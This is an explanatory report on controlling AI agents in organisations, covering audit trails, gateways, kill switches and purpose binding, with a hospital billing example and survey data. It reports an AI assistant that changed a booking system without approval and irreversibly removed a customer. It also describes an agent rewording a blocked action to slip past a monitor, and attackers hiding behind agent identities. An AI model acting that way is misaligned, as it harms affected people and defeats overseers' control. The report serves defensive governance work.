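# Audit trails, gateways and containment controls for governing AI agents

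## What happens when an agent acts on data, and which controls apply

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other systems, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use agents to read records, query databases and send messages. Each request an agent makes to another system is called a tool call. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

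Organisations have five main ways to control what agents do with data. Discovery identifies which agents exist. Runtime protection inspects an agent while it runs to detect or block attacks and errors. An audit trail records what the agent did. A gateway is a checkpoint that the agent's calls must pass through. Containment controls stop the agent or limit what it can reach.

On 25 March 2026, during the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, Tim Freestone wrote in *RSAC 2026 Proved the Industry Agrees on the Problem* (2026) that discovery and runtime protection were outpacing audit trails, central gateways and containment controls. *RSAC 2026* (2026), a review by NAND Research, an analyst firm that works with technology vendors, reached a similar conclusion. Freestone is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, which sells data-layer controls, meaning controls at the point where an agent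 reads or changes data. Kiteworks (2026) had announced such a product for agents two days before his article appeared. Because Freestone has a commercial interest in the claim, it needs testing against other evidence.

### One billing email, step by step

A hypothetical hospital group runs 40 agents, which together make 200,000 tool calls a day. A clerk asks the billing agent to send an insurer a summary of the treatment behind a claim. The agent emails a summary that wrongly includes a second patient's record, even though no attacker is involved and no system has broken down.

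The clerk's instruction is proper, so there is no reason for any control to stop it. By this point, the hospital should already have used discovery to find out that the agent exists, who owns it and what it can reach. Runtime protection can check the instruction for signs of an attack, such as planted text meant to redirect the agent, but it would find none here. The audit trail should record the clerk's name and request, because they are needed to answer every later question about authority.

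Next the model chooses a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) describes the sequence. The client, the program running the agent, requests a list of tools from a server. The model selects one, the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. In the example, the agent calls a patient search with a surname and an admission date, although the claim includes a patient number. A gateway between client and server would receive the whole call and could block any search without a patient number. A person could also refuse the call, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to do so. However, the hospital's agents make more than two calls a second around the clock, so one person could not review them all.

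The call reaches the database under a service account credential that several billing agents share and that can read every patient's billing record. The database checks whether the account may read a record but has no information about the clerk's task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a workflow of this kind needs a separate authorisation at each boundary it crosses, since permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it. A containment control would be effective at this step, because if the credential gave access only to the record of the patient on the claim, the agent could not retrieve the wrong one, whatever it searched for. Restricting an agent to the data and actions that its stated task requires is known as purpose binding.

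The shared account also makes the audit logs weaker evidence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes an attacker who takes over a procurement agent's privileges. Because the attacker acts under a trusted agent identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

The search matches two patients, and the database returns both records. The patient numbers are still in separate fields, so a simple program could count them and find one too many. Runtime protection that inspects results could halt the task here. The database log will probably show that the account ran a search. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a log entry omits the arguments and the returned data, it covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct the action from it.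 If an outside company hosts the language model, the second patient's record is disclosed outside the hospital as soon as the client passes the result to the model. Zhou and Zhang treat the transfer of data to a hosted service as a separate boundary.

The model then writes a summary that draws on both records, and the agent calls the email tool. The recipient is an insurer the hospital deals with every day, so a gateway that checks only addresses lets the message through. A gateway that reads the body could still miss the second patient, who may appear in the free text only as a diagnosis or a date. Once the mail server has sent the message, no control inside the hospital can reliably recall it. A kill switch, which immediately ends an agent's ability to act, would only prevent further emails.

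A hospital in Ontario had a comparable breach. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the transcription tool Otter.ai joined a meeting of liver specialists in September 2024 through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. The tool recorded a discussion of seven patients and automatically emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript. The hospital had never approved the tool and learned of the recording from that email. It then cancelled the tool's invitation and told recipients to delete the message. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

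### Telling the five controls apart

Each control deals with a different question about the billing agent.

| Control | Question | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which agents exist, who owns them and what can they reach? | Lists the billing agent, its owner and the shared account |
| Runtime protection | Does this input, output or behaviour point to an attack or an error? | Flags a search result with two patient numbers |
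| Gateway | May this call go through? | Refuses a search that lacks a patient number |
| Containment | What is the most the agent can do, and how can someone stop it? | Limits the credential to one patient; disables the agent |
| Audit trail | What did the agent do, to whose data and under what authority? | Links the clerk, the agent, both records and the email |

One product may perform several of these five functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all five under somewhat different names: a trusted registry of agents, runtime monitoring, unified audit logs, a central policy decision for each request, and isolation that limits the damage when an agent fails.

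Gateways and runtime protection overlap the most. A gateway is the only route for calls, so a rule the hospital sets there applies to every agent behind it. Runtime protection relies on inspection and may run inside the agent's own software, where it has access to the model's inputs and outputs. It can miss what happens after that, since tools may act outside the monitoring boundary, as the directorate's guidance warns. Containment does not rely on judging calls, so an account without permission to read psychiatric notes cannot read them even if every inspection fails.

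### Why blocking and recording come apart

A runtime check can stop an action without leaving any record an auditor could use. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a monitor suspends each call the agent proposes, projects the state the call would produce and tests that state against the policy. If the policy allows it, the tool runs and the new state takes effect. If the policy forbids it, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state so that its own state is the same as before the call, and returns feedback so the agent can try something else.

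Nothing in that cycle requires a lasting record. Nian and colleagues found that two research systems of this type, AgentSpec and AGrail, gate actions and hold a run's history in memory but keep no durable audit record. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol requires servers to implement access controls but only recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes.

The missing record matters most when an agent retries a blocked action. Suppose a monitor blocks the billing agent's first email, the agent rewords it and the new version passes. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or one reworded to get past the monitor. Nian and colleagues propose that the component that decides whether to allow or block an action also emit a signed, timestamped record of each decision. This seems the obvious remedy, since that component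 already has the call and the policy.

Logs have the opposite weakness. A mail server typically logs a request while carrying it out or just afterwards, so the log entry cannot stop the request. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym-booking system without approval. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Even a perfect log would only have helped the gym explain the change afterwards.

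Even when a log exists, it may not show whether access was authorised. In another Ontario case, the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner dealt with a hospital clerk who had admitted to viewing patient records without authorisation. The clerk had opened records many times, yet the hospital could not identify any unauthorised access from its audit results and later submitted that the access may have been appropriate. An access log shows that someone opened a record, but it also has to capture, or point to, whether the person's work required it.

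### What "enforceable" and "auditable" mean

Freestone and NAND Research both say the lagging infrastructure is the part that makes governance or controls enforceable and auditable. Neither article defines "enforceable" or "auditable". A rule is enforceable if a mechanism applies it whatever the agent does, and auditable if someone can later establish whether the agent followed it.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000), the classic analysis of enforceability, considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and what it is attempting now, not on what it will do later or might have done instead. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only "safety properties", which are rules for which every violation happens at a definite point and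 nothing the program does afterwards can repair it.

His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The mechanism needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the mechanism moves to "file read" and then permits anything except a send. If the program tries to send a message from that state, the mechanism terminates the program.

The billing agent could not work under that rule, because its job is to read records and then send summaries. The hospital wants a narrower rule that stops information about one patient from flowing into a message about another. Schneider found that information flow, in the general sense, is not a safety property, because whether information flowed in one run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. Mechanisms meant to prevent such flows instead enforce a stricter rule, which may also forbid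 harmless actions.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this analysis to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray requires a gate to block every forbidden action and leave every compliant sequence of actions unchanged. A gate can meet both requirements when it enforces a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, which takes only a counter, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce because the gate must rely on a fallible classifier to determine whether the text contains personal information. With a given classifier, reducing missed violations generally means blocking more legitimate emails.

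A rule can be enforceable without being auditable. Suppose a gate limits the billing agent to 300 record searches an hour, keeping the count in memory and resetting it every hour. The agent cannot exceed the limit, but if the gate saves nothing and the database log shows only the shared service account, nobody can confirm from the records a month later that the limit held on a particular afternoon. The hospital could fix this by saving the counts.

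The reverse case, a rule that a log can check but a gate cannot enforce, has no such fix. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) discusses a rule, modelled on the US health privacy law HIPAA, that a hospital must respond within 30 days when a patient asks for her own information. A log that holds the request, the reply and their dates lets an auditor check the deadline. A gate cannot enforce it, because a gate can only refuse actions and the violation here is a failure to act. Ray proves a related result for the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate cannot retract a payment once the agent has made it, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm.

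Auditing also has limits, because software can do only part of it. Garg and colleagues estimated that, of the 84 HIPAA clauses governing the transmission of health information, a program could check every condition automatically in 17 and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. Many of the remaining conditions require human judgement, such as whether a particular purpose counts as treatment.

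What the hospital's controls can do therefore depends largely on how it words its rule. Enforcing "No summary may contain another patient's information" requires reading free text, which Garg and colleagues assigned to human input and Ray assigns to a fallible classifier. A gateway or the database can enforce "The agent may retrieve only the record whose patient number appears on the claim" by comparing two numbers before any data moves, and a log can preserve both numbers for an auditor. This narrower rule would have prevented the email to the insurer, though it would not catch a note about another patient misfiled in the correct record.

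## How far these controls lag behind, and why

Surveys from several sources show that many organisations using AI cannot say how they would stop an agent, hold it to its task or reconstruct what it did. The surveys give weaker support to the other half of Freestone's claim, that discovery and runtime protection are further along. The market has changed since March 2026, and vendors now widely sell gateways, agent logs and stop controls. The main shortfall is that too few organisations use them.

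### Reading the two Kiteworks surveys

Freestone's figures come from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), which surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025. Nearly all worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Of these organisations, 58 per cent had continuous monitoring of AI and 59 per cent had people reviewing what it did. Only 40 per cent had a kill switch, 37 per cent had purpose binding and 43 per cent had a central gateway for AI data. Kiteworks concluded that organisations had invested in watching agents but neglected ways to stop them, and put the gap at 15 to 20 points.

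Comparing different controls makes the gap much smaller. In the same survey, 46 per cent of organisations checked the inputs to their AI systems, which is runtime protection, and 45 per cent could isolate those systems from the network, which is containment. Kiteworks left input checking out of its comparison. It also classed data minimisation, which 56 per cent had, as monitoring, although giving an agent only the data it needs limits what the agent can reach.

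Audit trails did not lag either, as two thirds of respondents reported "evidence-quality" ones, more than reported continuous monitoring. But the question was in a group about incident response in general, so the hospital could truthfully have answered yes because of its patient-record log, even with no usable record of its agents. Freestone also wrote that 61 per cent of organisations have fragmented logs. Kiteworks derived that figure from answers about how unified an organisation's data exchange is, assuming that everyone without a unified system has fragmented logs. Kiteworks reports the same four answer shares (39, 34, 16 and 11 per cent) elsewhere for data tagging, so it is unclear which question respondents answered.

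The 2025 figures look worse for health care, where 77 per cent of respondents had no central gateway and 68 per cent had no purpose binding. Kiteworks does not say how many health-care respondents there were, but the percentages it prints for their controls all correspond to whole numbers out of 22, so the 77 per cent is probably 17 people.

Kiteworks surveyed 459 people in the second quarter of 2026 for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report*. Most of the figures are lower, and Kiteworks concluded that the gap had widened.

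| Control | Late 2025 (225 respondents) | Second quarter of 2026 (459 respondents) | Upper limit among organisations with AI in production, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 58% | No matching item | – |
| Anomaly detection or behavioural monitoring | 40% | 31% | 48% |
| Human review | 59% | 30% | 47% |
| Kill switch | 40% | 30% | 47% |
| Purpose binding | 37% | 26% | 41% |
| Central gateway | 43% | 43%, without a chart | – |

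The 2026 percentages are shares of all 459 respondents, but only 64 per cent of them had AI in production, so the last column adjusts for this. If only organisations with AI in production have kill switches, the 30 per cent of respondents with one make up 47 per cent of that group. The true share could be lower, since some respondents may have prepared a kill switch before deploying anything. In the 2025 survey only 4 per cent reported no AI use, so its 40 per cent was already close to a share of AI users. On this basis, kill switches may have become slightly more common between the two surveys.

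Even the 64 per cent covers any organisation that has built AI into internal systems or uses an outside AI platform, including chatbots and writing assistants, so it is not a count of organisations with agents. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) cites the research firm's own survey from late 2025, in which 24 per cent of organisations had agentic AI in production and 50 per cent were piloting it. USDM's *Agents Without Owners* (2026), a consultancy's account of the conference, reports that a Cisco vice president presented survey data in which 85 per cent of organisations were adopting agents and 5 per cent had scaled them to production. If Forrester's 24 per cent held for Kiteworks' respondents, more of them would have a kill switch than have agents in production.

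A yes in these surveys also applies to the whole organisation, however many agents it runs, so the hospital would count as having a kill switch even if it could stop only three of its 40 agents.

The apparent fall in monitoring, from 58 to 31 per cent, comes from comparing two different items. Kiteworks itself compares the 2026 item, "AI-specific anomaly detection and behavioral monitoring", with the 2025 figure for anomaly detection, which was 40 per cent. That match is also uncertain, because one passage of the 2025 report calls the item "AI-powered anomaly detection", which could mean a tool that uses AI to find any kind of anomaly. The figures for human review are also hard to compare, because the 2026 question covered only high-risk actions. The 2026 survey does allow a comparison within a single sample, where the figures for watching agents and stopping them are similar: 31 per cent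 for behavioural monitoring, 30 per cent for human review, 30 per cent for a kill switch and 26 per cent for purpose binding. The figure for discovery is higher, if an inventory is a fair measure of it, since 44 per cent had included AI systems in their data inventory.

Different respondents and different wording are a more likely explanation for the ten-point fall than a real decline. It is hard to believe that many organisations removed their kill switches within six months. Chance would produce a difference that large between two random samples of these sizes only about one time in a hundred, but neither sample was random. The 2025 survey included Australia, where 57 per cent had a kill switch, the highest share of any country reported. At least half of the 2026 survey's respondents were European, and no more than 6 per cent came from outside Europe, North America, the Middle East and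 Africa.

Several of the 2026 figures contradict each other. Kiteworks puts the share with a kill switch at 30 per cent in its summary and 21 per cent in its main findings. A note beside one chart supports the 30 per cent figure and defines a kill switch as a formal, documented capability to end an agent's operations on demand. The share without tamper-evident audit trails is 67 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another.

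The audit-record figures matter most here, but they are inconsistent. The text repeatedly says that 50 per cent of organisations cannot produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day, and this is the better figure because the detailed chart supports it. In that chart, 17 per cent can produce the record within an hour, another 33 per cent within a business day by hand, 40 per cent within a week and 10 per cent not at all, which adds up to 100 per cent. The summary instead gives 27 per cent as the share that can produce the record within a business day, and a table comparing the two years gives 73 per cent as the share that cannot. The table also gives 73 per cent as the earlier forecast, but the 2025 report contains no such number for audit records.

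According to notices in both reports, Kiteworks used AI to analyse the data and help produce the text, which may explain some of these errors. The company also sells the controls whose absence it measures. Its data can still support a rough estimate that, among large organisations with AI in production, at most a third to a half have a formal way to terminate an agent, depending on which kill-switch figure is right. Of those with AI in production, 23 per cent had never tested whether they could terminate one.

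### Figures from other sources

The largest poll comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. It sells AI training and credentials but has no gateway or logging product to promote. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent said within an hour, and 7 per cent said longer. In the European part of the poll, which ISACA (2026) released separately, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said within half an hour.

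"Do not know" is weaker evidence of a missing control than "cannot". An auditor at the hospital might not know that the IT desk can disable the billing agent's account in a minute. Of the respondents who gave a time, about four in five said they could halt the system within an hour. Respondents should be more likely to know about procedures, but in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Only 12 per cent said that their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. That is probably the most useful figure in the poll, because respondents could check both the process and the testing.

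ISACA's results show no large gap between organisations' ability to watch AI systems and their ability to stop them. In 36 per cent of organisations, people approved most AI-generated actions before execution, while 32 per cent could halt a system within an hour. Somewhat more respondents, 43 per cent, had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. That confidence does not establish that their records were complete, and the questions covered all kinds of AI systems, not only agents.

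*The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), from the analyst firm IDC, reports that 60 per cent of security leaders lack basic containment controls for agents and 35 per cent cannot shut down a rogue agent once it is running. If 35 per cent cannot, as many as 65 per cent can, roughly twice the share that Kiteworks found. Both figures could be right, since an organisation may be able to switch off an agent without having a formal, documented kill switch. But IDC's article is a marketing post by its director of content marketing and gives no sample size, date or question wording for either number, so its figures add little to the evidence.

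*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problems of self-reporting by looking at products. It records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Documentation for 20 agents described a pause or stop mechanism. Only 10 agents offered detailed traces of their actions, and 12 had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a rate limit. Sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, was documented for 9.

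Among these products, a stop button was twice as common as a detailed trace, which does not fit the idea that organisations can watch agents but cannot stop them. The button may be crude, though. On some enterprise platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which at the hospital would mean halting 40 agents to deal with one. Four products that run autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

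Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. A missing entry may therefore mean only that the developer has not publicly documented a control. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, has no documented sandbox, but its agents work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. The index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use, so it would probably miss many of the agents a hospital runs.

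### What was on sale in March 2026, and since

The conference announcements offer a direct check on the part of Freestone's claim that concerned products. SecurityWeek's *RSAC 2026 Conference Announcements Summary (Day 1)* (2026) has 50 entries, and those for Astrix, BeyondTrust, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Snyk include agent discovery. Runtime protection is just as easy to find. Sysdig launched detection of risky behaviour by coding agents, and Upwind described a system for spotting malicious prompts. Forrester notes that Geordie AI, which won the conference's startup contest, finds agents across an organisation and observes what they do as they run.

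Vendors also showed gateways and containment controls. Cisco announced a gateway for agents' tool traffic, along with task-based permissions and open-source software for sandboxing agent skills. Operant AI released a product that blocks actions outside an agent's permitted data and workflows, which comes close to purpose binding. NVIDIA described OpenShell, a runtime that applies its limits in the agent's environment, where the agent cannot change them, though OpenShell was still in early preview. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks also had a gateway for Model Context Protocol traffic.

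Audit trails fit Freestone's description better. Of the 50 entries in SecurityWeek's summary, only the one for Kiteworks' own product mentions an audit log of agents' actions. Other products may well keep logs that their makers did not think worth announcing.

Fernando Montenegro and Mitch Ashley (2026), of the analyst firm Futurum, similarly complained after the conference that vendors kept promising a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person would review, when or how much. They considered audit trails necessary but too narrow, because a list of actions does not explain the decisions that connect them. They also found that the security of agent protocols was hardly discussed as a subject of its own, despite the gateways on display. They expected the missing controls to come mainly from the big platforms on which companies build agents, such as those of Microsoft, Google, Amazon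 and Salesforce.

The consultancy Bain says the major platforms have identity, a registry of agents, a gateway, evaluation and observability built in. It argues that most organisations must now choose whose control layer to adopt and where to add their own. IDC divides the platforms on sale in September 2026 into two groups. Microsoft's Agent 365, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI Control Tower are built around business applications, while Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder leave more of the design to the customer's engineers.

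Vendors have changed their emphasis too. *AI governance shifts toward provable control* (Nashawaty, 2026) described a move from knowing what an agent did to proving that it had the authority to do it. The article draws on a conversation with two vendor employees, from Traefik Labs and SUSE, so it is better evidence of what sellers now promise than of what customers have installed. In October 2026 Anthropic added an export of agents' execution traces to its managed agent service, and IBM introduced an identity product for agents. An analyst at Futurum argued that Anthropic's traces could not serve as the audit record on their own.

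By late 2026 an organisation can buy nearly everything that Freestone found lacking, but buying a platform does not by itself put the organisation's agents under control. Staufer and colleagues found that builder platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave the customer to set them up. For 7 of the 13 enterprise products in their index, they found descriptions of such options but none of sandboxing or containment. HubSpot requires human approval of actions by default, but an agent triggered automatically by a data change can run without it.

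A platform's gateway also covers only the agents that pass through it. Suppose the hospital builds 25 of its agents on Microsoft's platform, gets 10 with its patient-record software and writes 5 itself. Switching on Microsoft's gateway would leave 15 agents outside unless the hospital rerouted them. IDC warns that rules designed for one type of platform rarely transfer cleanly to the other. Kiteworks' 43 per cent is the only adoption figure for central gateways in these surveys, and it first appeared in the survey of late 2025. The 2026 report presents the same number as a finding of its own survey, but without a chart or the wording of the question. Nobody has yet published a good measure of how many organisations have switched on the gateways that now come with their platforms.

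### Why the controls lag

None of these surveys reports why organisations lack a given control. Some conditions that could explain the lag are well documented, but any link between them and the lag is an inference.

**Separate logs** are the explanation with the most direct evidence. In the 2026 survey by Kiteworks, 40 per cent of respondents, labelled "multi-source" in the chart, needed up to a week to produce a complete audit record. More than half used at least four platforms to exchange sensitive data. The problem can arise even with a single supplier. VentureBeat describes Microsoft as having spread agent governance across four products. For the billing email, the hospital would need entries from the agent platform, the patient database, the company hosting the model and the mail server. Each system has its own identifiers and clock, and the hospital controls only some of the systems.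 Staufer and colleagues make the same point about enterprise platforms in general, where the supplier cannot see every use of an agent and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

Gateways take more effort to install than discovery tools, at least judging by how the products connect. SecurityWeek reports that Astrix finds agents through integrations with AI platforms, the credentials that agents use, and readings from sensors a customer already has. Cisco's gateway works only when tool traffic goes through it. The hospital could therefore begin discovery with records it already keeps, but to use a gateway it would have to change the connections of 40 agents and test every one. This extra work probably slows adoption.

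Kiteworks offers a related explanation, but without data. It says monitoring is easier to deploy because logging requires no change to a system's architecture. That alone would make audit trails easy to deploy too, yet Freestone puts them among the controls that lag. The likely reason is that log entries are easy to collect but hard to join into a record that someone else can rely on.

There is also some evidence that record formats are unsettled. In April 2026 Montenegro and Ashley wrote that vendors had yet to define what evidence of an agent's behaviour they produce or which governance mechanisms use it. A buyer who builds an archive around one vendor's format may have to rebuild it later. That is a reason to wait, though no survey has shown that buyers are waiting because of it. Anthropic's trace export uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software, so formats may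 be settling, at least in part.

Controls lag partly because agents change too fast for slow projects to keep up. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* reports on 95 engineering leaders with AI agents in production. Among those in regulated enterprises, 70 per cent rebuild their agent software every three months or faster. The group is small, and Cleanlab sells software for making AI reliable. If the hospital replaced its agent framework every quarter, it would have to reconnect its gateway and recheck its log fields each time. Discovery tools are less affected, because keeping an inventory only requires them to detect that something new has appeared.

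Audit trails may lag because a detailed record is most useful after an incident, while a list of unknown agents gives a security team something to act on the same day. This is an inference, and some evidence runs against it. In the 2026 survey by Kiteworks, 27 per cent of organisations had received an audit finding from a customer or partner that required correction in the past year, and 45 per cent ranked evidence-quality audit trails among their three biggest compliance challenges. Regulated organisations, at least, have reasons to keep good records before anything goes wrong. The lag may instead reflect more pressing costs, since Futurum reported in October 2026 that overspending on AI was taking money from monitoring budgets.

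Organisations may be slow to adopt these controls because security teams get blamed when a control interrupts legitimate work. This explanation is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it. Suppose a hospital's gateway refuses every patient search that lacks a patient number. A clerk with an incomplete claim finds the billing agent blocked and complains. The same rule prevents misdirected emails, but nobody thanks the security team because nobody sees the emails that weren't sent. S&P Global's analyst notes on the conference (2026) reported that "do nothing" remained the strongest competitor to the roughly 650 vendors there, which fits this explanation but also fits several others. Counting the gateways that organisations run in recording mode, with blocking switched off, would be a fair test.

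These controls lag partly because a gateway involves several departments, and many organisations have not decided who is in charge. Kiteworks found in 2026 that 39 per cent of organisations added the governance of AI data to someone's existing job, while 24 per cent had a dedicated team. In ISACA's poll, 20 per cent did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. A general lack of money seems to matter less. Organisations that spent at least a quarter of their IT budget on security scored 39.7 out of 100 on Kiteworks' measure of security controls, against 39.2 for all respondents.

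Outside pressure seems to matter more, although the evidence is only a correlation. In Kiteworks's 2025 survey, organisations whose boards treated AI governance as a leading topic were 26 points ahead on purpose binding. Among organisations not affected by the EU's AI Act, 72 per cent lacked purpose binding, compared with 63 per cent overall. Organisations whose boards ask about AI may already have been better run.

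Garrett Bekker, an analyst at S&P Global, compares the order in which security products for agents are developing with that of earlier cloud security products. He recalls that cloud access security brokers, which watch and control employees' use of cloud services, most commonly started with discovery, as did tools that check the settings of online applications. Once customers could see the problem, they soon wanted to do something about it. This precedent is documented only by his recollection, without dates or adoption figures. It explains why discovery came first, but not how long controls should take to follow. The wave of gateways and identity products later in 2026 is consistent with it.

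Cause and effect may also run the other way, with some organisations having few agents in production because they lack the controls. In the Cisco data that USDM reported, the main barrier to scaling agents was trust, security and unresolved questions about access control. The 2025 Kiteworks survey is consistent with this. Among organisations just starting with AI, 81 per cent lacked purpose binding and 79 per cent lacked a kill switch, far more than in the whole sample. The lack of a kill switch becomes a danger only if an organisation deploys agents before building one.

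## Deciding what the record must be able to answer

Most organisations in Kiteworks' late-2025 survey called their own logs "evidence-quality". Whether a log deserves that label depends on what an investigator will need to find out from it. A hospital should therefore write down the questions an investigator would ask, list the fields needed to answer them, and only then compare products. It should do this before an incident, because a field that no system captured usually can't be recovered afterwards.

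Suppose the insurer calls the day after the billing email to say it received a second patient's details. The investigator will ask what the agent read and sent, what happened in between, whether this broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the log is trustworthy. In April 2026, Nian and colleagues turned these five questions into a framework, using a similar example, an agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing too much.

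### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is what protects the record from alteration. Each part has a condition that the record must meet and two measures of how well the record meets it. The fields in the table are ones the hospital might choose for the billing email.

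| Part | Condition | Fields for the billing email | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action recoverability | Search terms, patient numbers returned, recipient, email text | Share of relevant actions on record; share of needed fields on record for each |
| Context (c) | Lifecycle coverage | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals, hand-offs | Share of phases on record; total length of the missing phases |
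| Compliance (ν) | Policy checkability | The rule in force and every field it depends on | Share of rules the record can decide; delay before a violation can be determined |
| Responsibility (r) | Responsibility attribution | Clerk, agent, tool, account, approver | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of chain recovered |
| Integrity (σ) | Evidence integrity | Signatures or other protection on the entries | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it |

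Some of these fields are easy to overlook. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends logging each version of a policy as a separate record, since someone investigating a January action in March needs the rule that applied in January. The system in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) can record who owns an email's destination and whether the sending account belongs to the company or to an individual. The hospital would need to know who owns the destination to enforce any rule about emails "outside the hospital", because the address alone may not show whether the destination is outside.

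The two measures for actions separate an action that is merely covered, because the log has some entry for it, from one that is recoverable, because the entry has enough fields to reconstruct it:

- Action coverage = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions
- Record fidelity = the average, over the covered actions, of needed fields on record ÷ needed fields

In the billing example, suppose the relevant actions are the patient search and the email. To reconstruct the search, an investigator needs its time, account, search terms and results, but the database log has only the time and account. To reconstruct the email, the investigator needs its time, sender, recipient and text, but the mail log lacks the text. Coverage is 2 ÷ 2, or 100 per cent, while fidelity is the average of 2/4 and 3/4, or 62.5 per cent. The missing fields include the only two that would reveal the second patient.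 Because fidelity gives every field equal weight, a log that scores 90 per cent could still lack the most important field.

Lifecycle coverage needs two measures for a similar reason. A log that covers nine tenths of a run's phases might be missing a single step or a thousand. An auditor cannot tell from either measure whether a phase never happened or happened but went unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase explicitly, but they regard this as an open problem.

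They call a run auditable when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the organisation sets, but they give no guidance on choosing those thresholds. They tested runtime logging and recovery from missing logs separately, and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### When a rule cannot be decided

A program can use log fields to check a rule such as "no email outside the hospital after reading patient data, unless a person approved it". The check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide, which is written ⊥.

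Proposition 1 in the framework gives a condition for the third result. Let F_π be the set of fields that rule π requires, S_π the steps whose entries could help decide it, and F̂(s; L) the fields about step s that log L preserves. Then:

If some field f in F_π is absent from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

If a required field f is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide the rule from the log, because deciding it requires every field in F_π to appear somewhere in those entries. This is true however many entries there are, so logging more events of the same kind cannot help.

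Here is a morning's log for the billing agent:

| Entry | Time | Task | Action | Recipient | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | A | Read patient record | – | – |
| 2 | 09:14:31 | A | Send email | Insurer | Clerk, 09:14:25 |
| 3 | 09:20:10 | B | Read patient record | – | – |
| 4 | 09:20:44 | B | Send email | Insurer | None |
| 5 | 09:31:05 | C | Read patient record | – | – |
| 6 | 09:31:37 | C | Send email | Hospital finance office | None |
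| 7 | 09:40:12 | D | Send email | Insurer | None |

If the rule applies within each task, the agent followed it in task A, where a clerk approved the email six seconds before it went out, and broke it in task B. The agent also followed the rule in task C, because the recipient is inside the hospital, and in task D, because it read no patient data for that task.

Without the approval column, entries 2 and 4 would differ only in their times and task labels, as each is an email to the insurer shortly after the agent read a patient record. An auditor could not tell which email was approved, and so could not decide whether either one broke the rule, even with another 200,000 entries that also lacked an approval field.

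Tasks C and D are still decidable, so the proposition needs careful reading. An email to the finance office complies whether or not anyone approved it, so checking it does not require the approval field. Garg and colleagues had already dealt with this in 2011 by treating each fact as true, false or unknown. In their logic, "the recipient is internal or a person approved" is true whenever the first half is true, even if the second is unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a shorter rule. For this log, the remainder would be whether a person approved entries 2 and 4 before the agent sent them, which the hospital could ask the clerks.

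Even with the column restored, "None" may mean that nobody approved the email or that the system lost the approval. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up to the framework, Zhao (2026) examines an invented firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment and is held on a separate authorisation server. One email has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, so it violates the policy if the server's log is complete for the period. For another email, the server's log no longer exists, and Zhao leaves the verdict undecidable because the approval may have been given and its record lost.

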